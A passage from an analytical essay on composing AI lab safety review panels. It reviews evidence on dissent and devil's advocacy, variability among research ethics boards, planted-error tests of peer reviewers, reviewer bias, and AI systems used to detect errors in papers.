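These results are compatible with Nemeth's if assigned dissent is better than none and sincere dissent is better still. Most of the management studies compared a devil's advocate with no dissent, while Nemeth mainly compared one with a sincere dissenter. Nemeth's devil's advocates also typed only a few scripted comments, whereas a formal critique requires a group to state and defend its assumptions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that this structure, rather than the disagreement, could explain the better decisions.

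Nemeth herself likes one version of assigned dissent. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview with Schlitz, she describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, whose staff choose a stock, spend several days writing pages on why the choice is wrong, and have to answer questions about what they wrote. She thinks this is about as close to real dissent as a group can get without a dissenter, though she gives no figures on whether it has improved the firm's investments. It seems to differ from ordinary devil's advocacy in giving the writers time to change their own minds.

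### What dissent costs

Disagreement made the discussions in Schulz-Hardt's experiment about 70% longer, which matters to a lab with a release date. It also causes bad feeling. Nemeth observes that people are drawn to devil's advocates because they want the stimulation of dissent without the conflict and dislike that come with it. But a devil's advocate doesn't reliably prevent the conflict. In Waddell's experiment, the groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions and also had more personal friction.

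Members may also be less committed to a decision they argued over. In Schweiger's 1986 experiment, the consensus groups made worse recommendations, but their members were more satisfied, more willing to accept the decision and keener to keep working together. *Distinguishing the effects of functional and dysfunctional conflict on strategic decision making* (1996) reports similarly contradictory effects on decision quality and acceptance in two samples of top management teams. Safety reviewers don't have to carry out the plan they are judging, but they do have to review the next model together, and they may stop sharing what they know if they dislike one another.

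Dissent is also hard on the dissenter. In Asch's experiments, students who disagreed alone hesitated, lowered their voices and smiled in embarrassment, even though the question was only about lines and had no bearing on their careers. A reviewer who holds up a launch may annoy the people who decide on promotions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn that members of real committees often keep their disagreements to themselves, in which case a lab gets no benefit from having recruited them.

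They suggest that a shared identity can reduce these drawbacks if members understand that disagreement improves decisions. This strengthens the case for asking candidates whether they care about safety, but not for screening them for factual beliefs, which would remove some of the disagreements that the shared identity is supposed to make bearable.

### Recruiting dissenters or appointing them

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) directly compared real disagreement with devil's advocacy, using 201 employees and managers rather than students. They worked in groups of three. Some groups agreed beforehand and others did not, and some used a devil's advocate. Groups tended to look for information that supported the option they already favoured, and real disagreement did more to prevent this than devil's advocacy did. Like Nemeth's experiments,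 this one measured how people handled a question rather than whether they got it right. Still, the two sets of results are consistent, and together they give a lab a moderately good reason to prefer real dissenters.

It's harder to say how much a lab would gain overall, because Asch's experiments and the hidden-profile experiments were all designed so that the majority's first view was wrong, and so can't show how often a dissenter talks a group out of a correct decision. Suppose a panel's first view is right in 90 of 100 cases, and that in the other 10 a dissenter raises the chance of a correct decision from 7% to 26%, as in Schulz-Hardt's experiment. The panel will get about two more of those 10 right. If the dissenter also overturns two of the 90 correct decisions, the total number of mistakes won't change. A safety panel might still accept that exchange, because misses usually do more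 harm than false alarms.

The experiments also support choosing reviewers who disagree about the specific decision, which is a narrower aim than hiring people with opposing views of AI. Schulz-Hardt's students disagreed about which pilot to hire, and nobody asked about their wider outlook. Two reviewers who disagree about whether labs should build AGI may still agree on what a virology result means, and two who share the company's philosophy may disagree about it. A lab could ask a larger pool of reviewers to write down a provisional verdict on each model, then choose a panel whose verdicts differ. If almost everyone in the pool gives the same verdict every time, the lab has reason to hire people who see things differently. Until it has hired them, it could have one reviewer spend a few days writing the case against release, which will probably help more than asking someone to play devil's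 advocate during the meeting.

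## What do research ethics boards show about who should sit on a review panel?

Medical research has had mixed review panels for decades. American law requires every institutional review board to include a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. An AI lab might want a similar panel, but researchers have studied how these ethics boards behave without finding out whether their decisions protect anyone.

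### The American membership rule

The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020) requires at least five members "with varying backgrounds". At least one must be mainly concerned with science and at least one with nonscientific matters. For at least one member, neither they nor their immediate family can have any other tie to the institution. One person can be both the non-scientist and the outsider, as Eder (2023) notes in *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*. A university could therefore meet these minimums with four of its own scientists and a lawyer who has no other tie to it.

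The regulation gives two reasons for having a mix of members. Varied backgrounds should make the review "complete and adequate", which helps the board catch problems. Expertise and diversity, including in race, gender and culture, should also "promote respect for its advice and counsel", so that other people accept the board's decisions. A lab could easily confuse these aims. A well-known outsider may make a safety panel more credible without helping it find more flaws.

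The rule deals with members' interests, not with whether they approve of medical research or share the university's mission. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may answer the board's questions about it but may not otherwise take part in the review. A board can invite specialists to help with matters its members don't understand, but the specialists can't vote.

*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) quotes a recommendation from international guidelines that boards should ideally include people who have been study participants, because they know things about taking part that professionals may not.

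### Same study, different decisions

A single study often runs at many hospitals, and until recently each hospital's own board usually had to approve it, so researchers could compare how different boards handled the same proposal. In *Variability in Local IRB Regulation*, the law professor Robertson describes a 2006 account by Green and colleagues, who sought approval for an observational study at 43 medical centres for US military veterans. They had designed the study to qualify for expedited review, a quicker procedure for low-risk research. Ten boards gave it expedited review, 31 required a full review, one exempted it from review although it didn't qualify for exemption, and one rejected it as too risky.

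Twelve centres asked for changes that would have directly increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. The approvals took 4,680 hours of staff time, or about 109 hours per centre. Robertson also cites a 2003 article by McWilliams and colleagues, in which 31 boards rated the risk of one genetic study anywhere from minimal to high.

Boards also disagreed about a trial of two ways to ventilate patients with acute lung injury. *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (2001) compares 16 of the boards. One waived the requirement for consent, five allowed patients or their families to consent by telephone, and three allowed prisoners to take part.

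Committees that review experiments on animals have similar problems, and researchers have tested for them more directly. Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, randomly sampled 50 American committees. Each supplied three protocols (research plans) it had recently reviewed, and another committee reviewed them again. The first and second committees' approval decisions were statistically unrelated. When one committee turned a protocol down, the other usually approved it. According to a passage quoted in *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research* (Rice, 2011), agreement was no better than chance even when the research was painful or fatal to the animals.

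Two committees can agree often by chance alone. If each approves 90 of every 100 protocols without regard to quality, they will agree on about 82, with both approving 81 and both rejecting one. *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012) reports that the committees in this experiment had approved 98% of their own protocols, or all but about three of the 150. With so few rejections, comparing approvals alone could miss a weak relationship between two committees' decisions.

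The committees disagreed about more than approval. According to Varga (2013), in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, they disagreed significantly on every aspect of the protocols except how much pain the animals would feel, the only aspect with detailed criteria for classifying the answer. Varga also describes a 1989 study in which Dresser gave four invented protocols to 32 committees. Those committees generally agreed that the protocols needed changes to reduce pain and other harm, but agreed less on how to judge whether using the animals was justified.

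Both results suggest that a lab would get more consistent judgments if it described each level of risk in detail. Written criteria don't guarantee agreement, though. Anthropic's three chemists disagreed widely about Mythos 5.1 even though the company had told them what the scores meant. Criteria also help less with questions such as whether a release's benefits justify its risks, where people disagree about what should count.

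### Which board was right?

If there was only one correct decision, the 43 veterans' centres can't all have made it, and we can't tell from their decisions which one it was.

| If the correct decision was | Boards that were right | Boards that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exemption | 1 | 42 |
| Expedited review | 10 | 33 |
| Full review | 31 | 12 |
| Rejection | 1 | 42 |

So at least 12 boards were wrong. Green and colleagues presumably thought 33 were, but they were the applicants, and a board that chose full review may have wanted to be careful. If most boards tend to play safe, the fact that 31 chose full review is weak evidence that the study needed it.

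More than one decision may also have been correct. Eder points out that boards can reasonably differ if they know about local conditions. A hospital that treats many prisoners, for example, has more reason than others to consider whether prisoners can refuse to take part. Robertson doubts that local conditions explain much, and asks whether people in Idaho are really more susceptible to risk than people in Arizona. He suspects that local policies and differences in administrators' training matter more, but he knows of no research that identifies the root cause.

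Rosenfeld's bioethics paper *Institutional Review Board Assessment* (2020) argues that boards should at least be consistent with their own past decisions or explain any departure from them. But Rosenfeld finds inappropriate consistency just as troubling as arbitrary inconsistency. For example, a board could be consistent while overlooking the same danger every time.

The consent forms in the lung trial are better evidence of the boards' accuracy than the disagreement over telephone consent, because federal regulations list the basic elements that a form should contain. Only three of the 16 approved forms contained them all. Six lacked one element, four lacked two, one lacked three and two lacked four, so 13 boards approved an incomplete form. Agreement between the boards would not have shown that they were right, since all 16 could have approved forms that lacked the same element.

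American regulations now require most multi-site trials to use a single board. This saves a lot of time and prevents contradictory decisions, but it doesn't make the single board's decision more likely to be right. It also hides disagreement between boards, because nobody sees what a second board would have decided. AI labs are already in that position. When only one panel in one company judges a model, its decision can seem more reliable than it is because there is no other decision to compare it with.

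### The missing evidence on effectiveness

In 2011 Abbott and Grady reviewed 43 studies of American ethics boards. The studies covered how boards were organised, how they worked and how much they varied, but none evaluated whether review protected the people in the research. Without a measure of success, nobody can tell whether a board with three outsiders does better than a board with one, or whether an ethicist adds more than another doctor.

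The gap doesn't seem to have closed. In 2023 Eder wrote that data on the quality and effectiveness of reviews were still absent. In a search that ended in February 2022, Tumilty and colleagues found 38 studies from around the world on board members and their expertise: 19 surveys, 13 interview studies, five case studies and one study based on a writing exercise. These methods can show what members think of their boards, but not whether a board's decisions kept anyone safe. Tumilty and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence about which mix of members and training makes a board most effective.

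The evidence is similar for animal research. In *How animal ethics committees make decisions*, Milford, De Clercq and colleagues (2025) found only 12 studies published between December 2012 and June 2024, and these examined how committees reach decisions rather than what then happened to the animals. Neither of the 2025 reviews was designed to find studies of outcomes, so they could have missed one, but convincing evidence that ethics review works would probably have attracted some attention.

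Committee members' opinions of their own work are poor evidence of how well they do it. In one American survey that Varga describes, 98% of respondents believed that their committees advanced animal welfare. But Milford and colleagues found that members' accounts of their work often don't match the records. Members said they searched thoroughly for ways to avoid using animals, but transcripts and documents showed that committees discussed this only sporadically. Members also said they made sure researchers used an appropriate number of animals, but the records showed that they often overlooked the question or treated it narrowly. A lab that asks its safety reviewers whether their reviews are thorough should expect similarly flattering answers.

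Approval rates are no better as a measure. Swedish committees approved the great majority of applications between 1989 and 2000, and required changes in 18.1% of those they approved. Nobody knows what share of applications deserved rejection, so high approval rates don't show that committees are too lenient, though some critics read them that way. Researchers may also write better applications because they know a committee will read them.

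Rosenfeld thinks it is a mistake to judge boards by how much harm they prevent. A board's job is to decide whether a study's risks are ethically acceptable, while the people running the study and monitoring its safety do more to prevent harm from day to day. A comparison group would also be very hard to find, since that would mean exposing people to research that no board had reviewed. These are good reasons not to expect a simple trial comparing review by a board with no review, but parts of a board's judgment can still be checked. A board can't decide whether a risk is acceptable without estimating how large it is, and events can show whether the estimate was wrong.

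European law makes it possible to check predictions of harm in animal research against what happened. Since 2013, it has required a rating of how severe each procedure will be before an experiment starts, and a report afterwards on how much each animal suffered. Varga proposes using animal suffering to assess committees' work. Comparing the ratings with the reports would show whose predictions were accurate, but not whether the experiment was worth doing. A lab could compare predictions about safeguards with results in the same way, but it would learn little about rare catastrophes.

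### What lay and outside members do

Nobody has measured how much outside members improve decisions, so the best available evidence is about what they do in meetings. For *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (2012), Lidz, Simon and colleagues recorded 17 board meetings at large medical research centres. They also interviewed 15 community members, who had no other tie to the institution, and 152 other members and staff.

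Boards usually assign each application to a few designated reviewers, who study it more closely than the other members do. Lidz and colleagues found that community members were rarely the primary reviewer and hesitated to take that role. When they were the second or third reviewer, they participated less than other members in the same position. But they played a markedly greater role when they were not designated reviewers. They paid more attention than other members to confidentiality and to what the consent form told participants. Lidz and colleagues concluded that community members provided a non-scientist's view of the research under review more than they represented the community.

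Tumilty and colleagues found the same pattern more widely, with lay members concentrating on the consent form and relying heavily on the scientists for the rest of the protocol. Scientists and doctors often dominate the discussion. In a British study, some members couldn't clearly say whether they were experts or lay people.

Outsiders' attention to consent forms did not prevent 13 boards from approving incomplete ones in the lung trial, though the forms might have been worse without them. A non-scientist is probably better at noticing a confusing sentence than a missing required paragraph, which a checklist would catch more easily.

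Profession and gender also affect how much members talk on other expert panels. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* analyses 658,954 words spoken by voting members in 49 meetings of panels that advise the US regulator on medical devices. After allowing for other factors, biostatisticians spoke 373 more words than physicians, and other non-physicians spoke 213 fewer. Women spoke 187 fewer words than men. Word counts don't measure influence, since a member who speaks once may raise the decisive objection. But an outsider who says nothing can't correct anyone, and what only that person knows goes unshared, as in the hidden-profile experiments.

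How a board defines an outsider's role may affect whether they speak. Tumilty and colleagues describe a study that compared non-scientists on ethics boards with members of community advisory boards, which advise researchers on behalf of local people. The non-scientists, whose job title described what they were not, thought of themselves as lacking expertise, while the community advisers thought of themselves as experts on their community and its experiences.

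Some non-scientists report a better experience. Eder cites a study of 28 non-scientists who served on the 14 boards of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. They said that they contributed actively and that other members listened. In contrast, studies at academic health centres found that non-scientist members felt unprepared and not respected. These are all self-reports, so they can't show which group caught more problems, but they suggest that outsiders' reluctance to speak isn't inevitable.

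A lab could apply this by appointing outsiders for their knowledge of a particular subject. A hospital infection-control doctor on a biology panel can judge how quickly an outbreak would be noticed, and a fraud investigator knows how criminals adapt when a bank blocks them. Both would have a reason to speak and a subject on which the lab's researchers should defer to them. Someone appointed as "the public's representative" would have neither, and might end up checking the report's wording.

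Boards can also have gaps in their scientific expertise. Only a minority of the studies reviewed by Tumilty and colleagues found that boards generally lacked the range of expertise they needed, but many described difficulties with unfamiliar subjects, including data science and new technologies. Outside specialists helped when boards brought them in, though little is known about how often boards do this. Safety panels will constantly face unfamiliar subjects, because each new model can do things that its reviewers have never had to assess.

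### Reviewing one's own colleagues

Most members of an ethics board work at the same institution as the people whose research they judge. For *Members of the Same Club*, Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 people, including 28 chairs or co-chairs, from 34 American institutions. One co-chair said "We are all part of the same club", and said that when a researcher came in to explain his study, the atmosphere was like a locker room. She wondered how far friendship affected the board's ability to protect people. Klitzman could not measure this, and the sample included only seven ordinary members, one of them from the community.

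Friendship is only one such interest. Some interviewees worked at institutions that hoped faster reviews would attract more business from drug companies. Members can also be rivals of the researcher under review, which might lead them to raise false alarms rather than miss problems. At one university, the administration stopped a study of whether its lower-paid employees had the same access to health care as its higher-paid ones. It cited confidentiality, but the person who described the case pointed out that the university itself was at risk if the study found unequal access.

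Junior reviewers have additional reasons to keep quiet. In *From anonymity to “open doors”*, one interviewee recalls a scientist who was new to the board and appalled by a colleague's badly planned study, but unwilling to approach him outside the meeting. "We just kind of limped along with it", the interviewee said. Many boards keep a study's reviewers anonymous to avoid this sort of friction. Anonymity would be harder to maintain in an AI lab where only three people understand the subject, since everybody would guess who wrote the objection.

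Boards don't always enforce their rules on financial conflicts. Klitzman cites a study in which 36% of board members had financial relationships with industry. Of these, 23% never disclosed the relationship to the board, and 19.4% always voted anyway. About a third of boards at medical centres did not require members to disclose financial conflicts.

Animal research committees are even more dominated by insiders. Hansen and colleagues obtained membership lists from 21 leading American institutions. The average committee had 23 members, of whom 67% were animal researchers, 15% were vets, 10% were outsiders and 8% were non-scientists from the institution. Animal researchers also made up 93% of committee chairs. Since these committees decide by majority vote, the researchers could approve a protocol even if everyone else objected.

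Hansen and colleagues argue that this imbalance biases committees towards approval. The work came partly from PETA, a group that campaigns against animal experiments, although the membership figures are from official records. They didn't compare committees with different mixes of members, and they left open whether composition is related to decisions. Sweden reserves half the seats on its committees for lay people and animal welfare experts, according to Hansen and colleagues, yet its committees have also approved most applications, which is a reason to doubt the argument. Outsiders may influence how researchers do an experiment more than whether they do it, since most of the changes that Swedish committees required were meant to make procedures less harmful.

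An AI lab that adopted the American conflict-of-interest rule would have trouble finding anyone on its staff who could vote, because a decision to hold back a major model could affect the value of employees' shares. Under a strict reading of the rule, employees could answer the panel's questions but not take part in its decision. Ethics boards let insiders vote and invite outside specialists to advise them. A lab that followed the rule strictly would have to reverse these roles, and the outsiders would need to know enough to tell when its researchers' advice was wrong.

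## How well do scientific peer reviewers find errors, and does it matter who they are?

Some medical journals have tested their usual reviewers by sending them a paper with deliberately added flaws and counting how many they report. The journals can score the reviewers because they know what the flaws are, whereas there is no known correct answer for scoring an ethics board's judgment of a study. Safety reviewers also spend much of their time checking other people's documents, so these experiments come close to testing a large part of their job.

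### How many planted errors reviewers find

For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues invented a trial of a migraine drug and wrote it up with 10 major and 13 minor errors. They sent it to all 262 reviewers of an emergency medicine journal, and 203 replied. These reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors on average, and 68% of the reviewers didn't realise that the results didn't support the conclusions.

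Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted and added eight weaknesses. Of the 420 reviewers they approached, 221 sent reports, which on average mentioned two of the eight. No reviewer found more than five, according to an early summary in the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts*.

The largest experiment used about 600 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal. Schroter, Black and colleagues sent each reviewer three test papers over several months, with nine major and five minor errors in each (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004). Their *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008) gives the results for each of the three test papers. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each one, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

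| Experiment | Major flaws planted | Average share found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 | 34% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 | 33% |

These counts probably understate how many errors reviewers can find. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one reviewer from a BMJ experiment recalled telling the journal that the paper was unpublishable, listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more. The experiment would have counted that reviewer as missing most of the errors. But stopping after finding fatal flaws can't explain why some reviewers recommended publication. In Baxt's experiment, the 15 reviewers who would have accepted the paper found 17% of the major errors, compared with 39% for those who rejected it.

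Some flaws are also much easier to find than others. BMJ reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, where something other than chance affected which patients got which treatment. For each paper, more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected it noticed this error. Errors to do with a study's context were harder to spot.

This makes adding reviewers less useful than it would be if their errors were independent. Suppose a third of the flaws are easy, and each reviewer finds 60% of those and 15% of the rest, or 30% overall. If every flaw were equally hard, three independent reviewers would together find 66%. With this mix, they find 94% of the easy flaws but only 39% of the hard ones, or 57% overall. Their errors are correlated even if they never speak to each other and have nothing in common, because the same flaws are hard for everyone.

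### What training, blinding and checklists do

Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned the BMJ reviewers to a day's workshop, a self-taught course or no training. On the next paper, the self-taught group found on average 3.14 of the nine major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the untrained group 2.13. Six months after the training, the untrained group found 2.71. The trained groups were still slightly ahead, at 3.37 and 3.18, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for reviewers' initial performance. More than 80% of those who took each kind of training had expected it to improve their reviews.

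An extra reviewer may help more than a course. The self-taught reviewers found about 35% of the major errors on that second paper, compared with 24% for untrained ones. Two untrained reviewers would together find 42% if they missed errors independently, and 33% if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. A lab choosing between the two options should probably add the reviewer, provided that the new one doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the first.

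Training also made reviewers stricter. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group, and the difference was similar on the third. Rejection was the right verdict, since all the papers were bad. But the reviewers never received a sound paper, so we can't tell whether training also led them to reject good work. The Baxt and Godlee experiments also measured missed errors but not false alarms.

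Other attempts to improve reviewers have mostly failed. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, although results varied a lot between trials. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, paired new reviewers with good senior ones for their first three reviews, which didn't help either. According to a Cochrane review of the evidence up to April 2022, it's unclear whether the trials measured quality properly. Most of the interventions were also brief, so the trials provide little evidence about the effect of a year of supervised practice.

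Godlee and colleagues had set out to test two other ideas, hiding the authors' names and asking reviewers to sign their reports. Neither affected how many weaknesses reviewers found. Reviewers who didn't know the authors' names were less likely to recommend rejection, though the difference was only just statistically significant. Hiding who wrote a safety plan might still be fair to its authors, but a lab shouldn't expect it to help reviewers find more flaws.

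A detailed checklist had a much larger effect. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers used an online tool to check whether reports of clinical trials contained the items they should. Across 120 trials, they caught 86% of the incompletely reported items, while the journals' usual reviewers caught 20%. They also noticed 61% of cases in which the researchers had switched the main outcome, compared with 11%. The comparison overstates the tool's benefit, because the usual reviewers were judging the whole paper and nobody had asked them to go item by item. The junior reviewers also raised more false alarms. Still, the gap of 66 percentage points in catching incomplete items is far larger than any gain from training, even though the reviewers using the tool had little experience.

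### Which reviewers find more

Reviewers differ widely in how many errors they find. On the first BMJ paper, they found an average of 2.58 with a standard deviation of 1.9, so finding one error and finding four were both common. It is hard to predict which reviewers will do well.

Editors seem able to tell who is good at finding errors after reading a few of their reviews. In *Reliability of editors' subjective quality ratings of peer reviews*, Callaham and colleagues (1998) followed 395 reviewers whose work editors had rated from 1 to 5. Of these, 124 had also reviewed a fictitious paper with planted flaws. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many of the flaws as poorly rated ones, and the correlation between a reviewer's average rating and the number of flaws they reported was .53. That correlation is higher than the .42 that Sackett and colleagues estimated for structured interviews.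 The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the editors had seen the reviewers do the job, but this is another argument for using work samples.

Two simpler measures were poor guides to how many flaws reviewers found: how often they recommended acceptance, and how often the editor's decision matched their advice. Similarly, a safety reviewer who objects to everything isn't necessarily rigorous, and one whose advice the release committee always follows may only be good at predicting what the committee wants.

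A reviewer's CV doesn't help much in predicting the quality of their reviews either. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal did not predict better reviews. However, an analysis in the Peer Review Congress abstracts found that people trained in statistics or epidemiology scored slightly higher, by a quarter of a standard deviation.

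Age mattered more in that analysis, with scores falling by one standard deviation between the ages of 30 and 50. (The abstract concludes that older reviewers wrote better reviews, but its own figures show the opposite.) EASE's *Performance of scientific peer reviewers* (2011), a summary of a 14-year study at one journal, reports that most reviewers' ratings slowly declined. Busy senior scientists may spend less time on each paper. Whatever the cause, a lab that checks its reviewers' skill when it hires them should check again later.

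### How a reviewer's beliefs affect what they find

For *Publication prejudices* (1977), the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 reviewers versions of a paper about whether rewarding people for an activity reduces their interest in it. They reviewed for a behavioural psychology journal, and most people in that field expected rewards to work. Every version described the same procedure, but the results supported that view, contradicted it, were mixed or were missing. Reviewers rated the methods much more highly when the results supported the field's view.

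Mahoney had also accidentally made a mistake in the manuscript. About 71% of the reviewers whose version contradicted the field's view noticed it, compared with 25% of those whose version agreed with it. This result is directly relevant to belief screening, but the evidence is weak because there were fewer than 20 reviewers per version on average and Mahoney hadn't planned the comparison.

In *Testing for the presence of positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues tested whether a paper's result affects how reviewers judge it. They wrote two versions of an invented trial for two orthopaedic journals, with the same planted errors in both. In one version a treatment worked better than the alternative, and in the other there was no difference. The 210 reviewers who replied found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference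 version. Reviewers recommended publishing the positive version 97% of the time and the no-difference version 80% of the time. They also gave the positive version's methods section a higher score, although the wording was the same.

Emerson's result has another possible explanation. When a trial finds no difference, a sensible reader asks whether a badly designed study missed a real one, and so has reason to look harder at the methods. The reviewers may have done this without ever wanting the treatment to work. The effect on a safety panel would be much the same either way. Most of the evidence a lab produces before a release is reassuring, and if everyone expected reassuring results, nobody has a particular reason to look for mistakes that could have produced them.

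The two experiments make it more likely that shared factual beliefs lead a panel to miss the same flaws, which until now has been an inference from how errors arise. They aren't a reason to prefer sceptics to people who are worried about AI, because a worried reviewer would presumably go easy on a badly designed experiment that made a model look dangerous. A panel with both kinds of reviewer would include someone with a motive to check the experiment whichever way it came out. A lab could also ask reviewers to judge the design of a test before anyone knows how the model did on it. Some journals already work this way, reviewing a study's methods and agreeing to publish it before the researchers collect data.

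### Knowledge and partiality

People who know a subject well usually have opinions about it and often have friends who work in it. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li tried to separate the effects of reviewers' expertise from those of their bias, using tens of thousands of grant applications to the National Institutes of Health. She counted a reviewer as close to an application if the reviewer had cited the applicant's earlier work, and judged the application's quality by the research that later came out of it. Reviewers favoured applications close to their own work, but they were also better at telling which of these were good, and this benefit slightly outweighed the harm from the favouritism. Li warns that insisting on impartial reviewers could make funding decisions worse.

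Kevin Boudreau and colleagues found an apparently opposite effect in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals that were closer to their own expertise, and they also marked down highly novel proposals. The study randomly assigned 150 medical research proposals among 142 evaluators, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs.

In *The sociology of scientific validity* (2018), Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues studied reviews of 7,981 neuroscience papers at the journal PLOS ONE, which tells its reviewers to consider only whether a paper is scientifically valid. They counted the steps between each reviewer and the paper's authors in a co-authorship network, where people who have written a paper together are one step apart. For each step closer, the reviewer's score was about 0.11 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4.

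These results are consistent if closeness to a subject and closeness to people affect reviewers differently. Boudreau's evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals, so they relied on their knowledge of the subject, and knowing more may have helped them see what could go wrong. Teplitskiy's reviewers could mostly see the names, but simple favours to friends can't explain his result, because even distant reviewers were kinder than very distant ones, and neither group had much to gain. Teplitskiy and colleagues think the reviewers belonged to schools of thought whose members find each other's methods convincing. If that is right, barring reviewers from judging close colleagues would leave most of the bias in place.

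A partial expert may still find more flaws than an impartial generalist. Emerson's reviewers found about half as many errors when the result was more welcome. As a rough illustration, suppose partiality halves an expert's detection rate in the same way. An expert who would otherwise find 60% of the flaws in a biology assessment would then find 30%, which is still better than an impartial generalist who finds 20%. But three experts from the same school will all be less careful with the same assessment. Once a lab has one such expert, the next reviewer should be equally knowledgeable but come from elsewhere, such as a virologist who has never worked with the lab's biology team and who learned to assess weapons risks in government. Teplitskiy and colleagues similarly recommend recruiting reviewers from different professional networks.

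### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested whether its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 the organisers randomly chose 170 of 1,678 submissions and gave each to two separate committees, as *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* explains. In 2021 the organisers repeated this with 882 papers, without telling the committees that the papers had been duplicated.

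In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same set of papers. It reported that one committee rejected 49.5% of the papers the other accepted in 2014, and 50.6% in 2021, by which time the conference had grown more than fivefold. The committees agreed more often than they would have by chance. Each accepted only about 23% of the papers in 2021, so if they had picked at random, the second would have rejected about 77% of the first one's choices.

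| Outcome per 100 papers | 2021 committees | Committees choosing at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both accept | 11 | 5 |
| Only one accepts | 23 | 35 |
| Both reject | 66 | 60 |

The committees in the 2014 experiment agreed more than chance would produce, unlike the animal research committees in Plous and Herzog's experiment, but who reviewed a paper still mattered a lot. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

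Conference committees choose the best papers for a limited number of places, and much of their disagreement is about whether an idea is interesting. Safety panels don't have to rank anything, so two of them might agree more often. Having a second panel judge some of the same cases would show whether they do, and which cases are close enough to depend on who is on the panel. The conference organisers accepted a paper reviewed by both committees if either wanted it and nobody had found a fatal flaw, which let in 92 papers that would otherwise have been rejected. A lab would want to do the reverse and look more closely at a case if either panel objected.

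### When AI does the checking

The first large experiments with AI in peer review used it to improve reviews that people had written. At ICLR 2025, another machine learning conference, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues randomly chose about half of the reviews to receive suggestions from a system of five language models (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). The system pointed out vague criticisms, rude remarks and questions that the paper had already answered. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Researchers who didn't know which version was which judged the revised reviews more informative. But the designers had instructed the system not to suggest new criticisms, so the experiment can't show whether AI helps people find errors.

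Studies from 2026 test AI directly, with the same method that the medical journals used.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems. The best, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Their own system, which looks up cited papers and runs code to check numbers, found 71% of the errors in astrophysics, while GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 61%. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 found 81% and their system 77%, a difference too small to show which is better.

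These rates are more than twice what the BMJ's reviewers achieved. The gap in ability may be smaller, because the papers and errors were different and a model doesn't stop reading after finding three fatal flaws. It may also have grown since, because AI companies have released stronger models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions the one comparison under similar conditions, an earlier experiment at a machine learning conference. Only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw, while GPT-4, now a very old model, could find some such flaws.

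Results were worse in *ProReviewer* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on 115 papers in which someone had altered a finding, result or conclusion so that the reasoning no longer held. The best system, built on a small model, caught 27% of these errors, while a different system running on a much larger model caught 21%. In some failures, the system had recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the final review.

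The evidence on false alarms is less clear. Zubeldia and colleagues ran their systems on clean copies of the papers, and most of the systems had false-positive rates below 10%. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, but the best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and someone would have to read them all. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that participants in a trial at the AAAI conference preferred AI reviews to human ones for technical accuracy, but complained that the AI had trouble telling which problems were important. Judging which problems are important is a large part of a safety reviewer's job at a lab.

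AI checkers could also show how many errors human reviewers miss. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes running one on 2,500 published papers from three machine learning venues. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, including at least one potentially serious mistake in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue.

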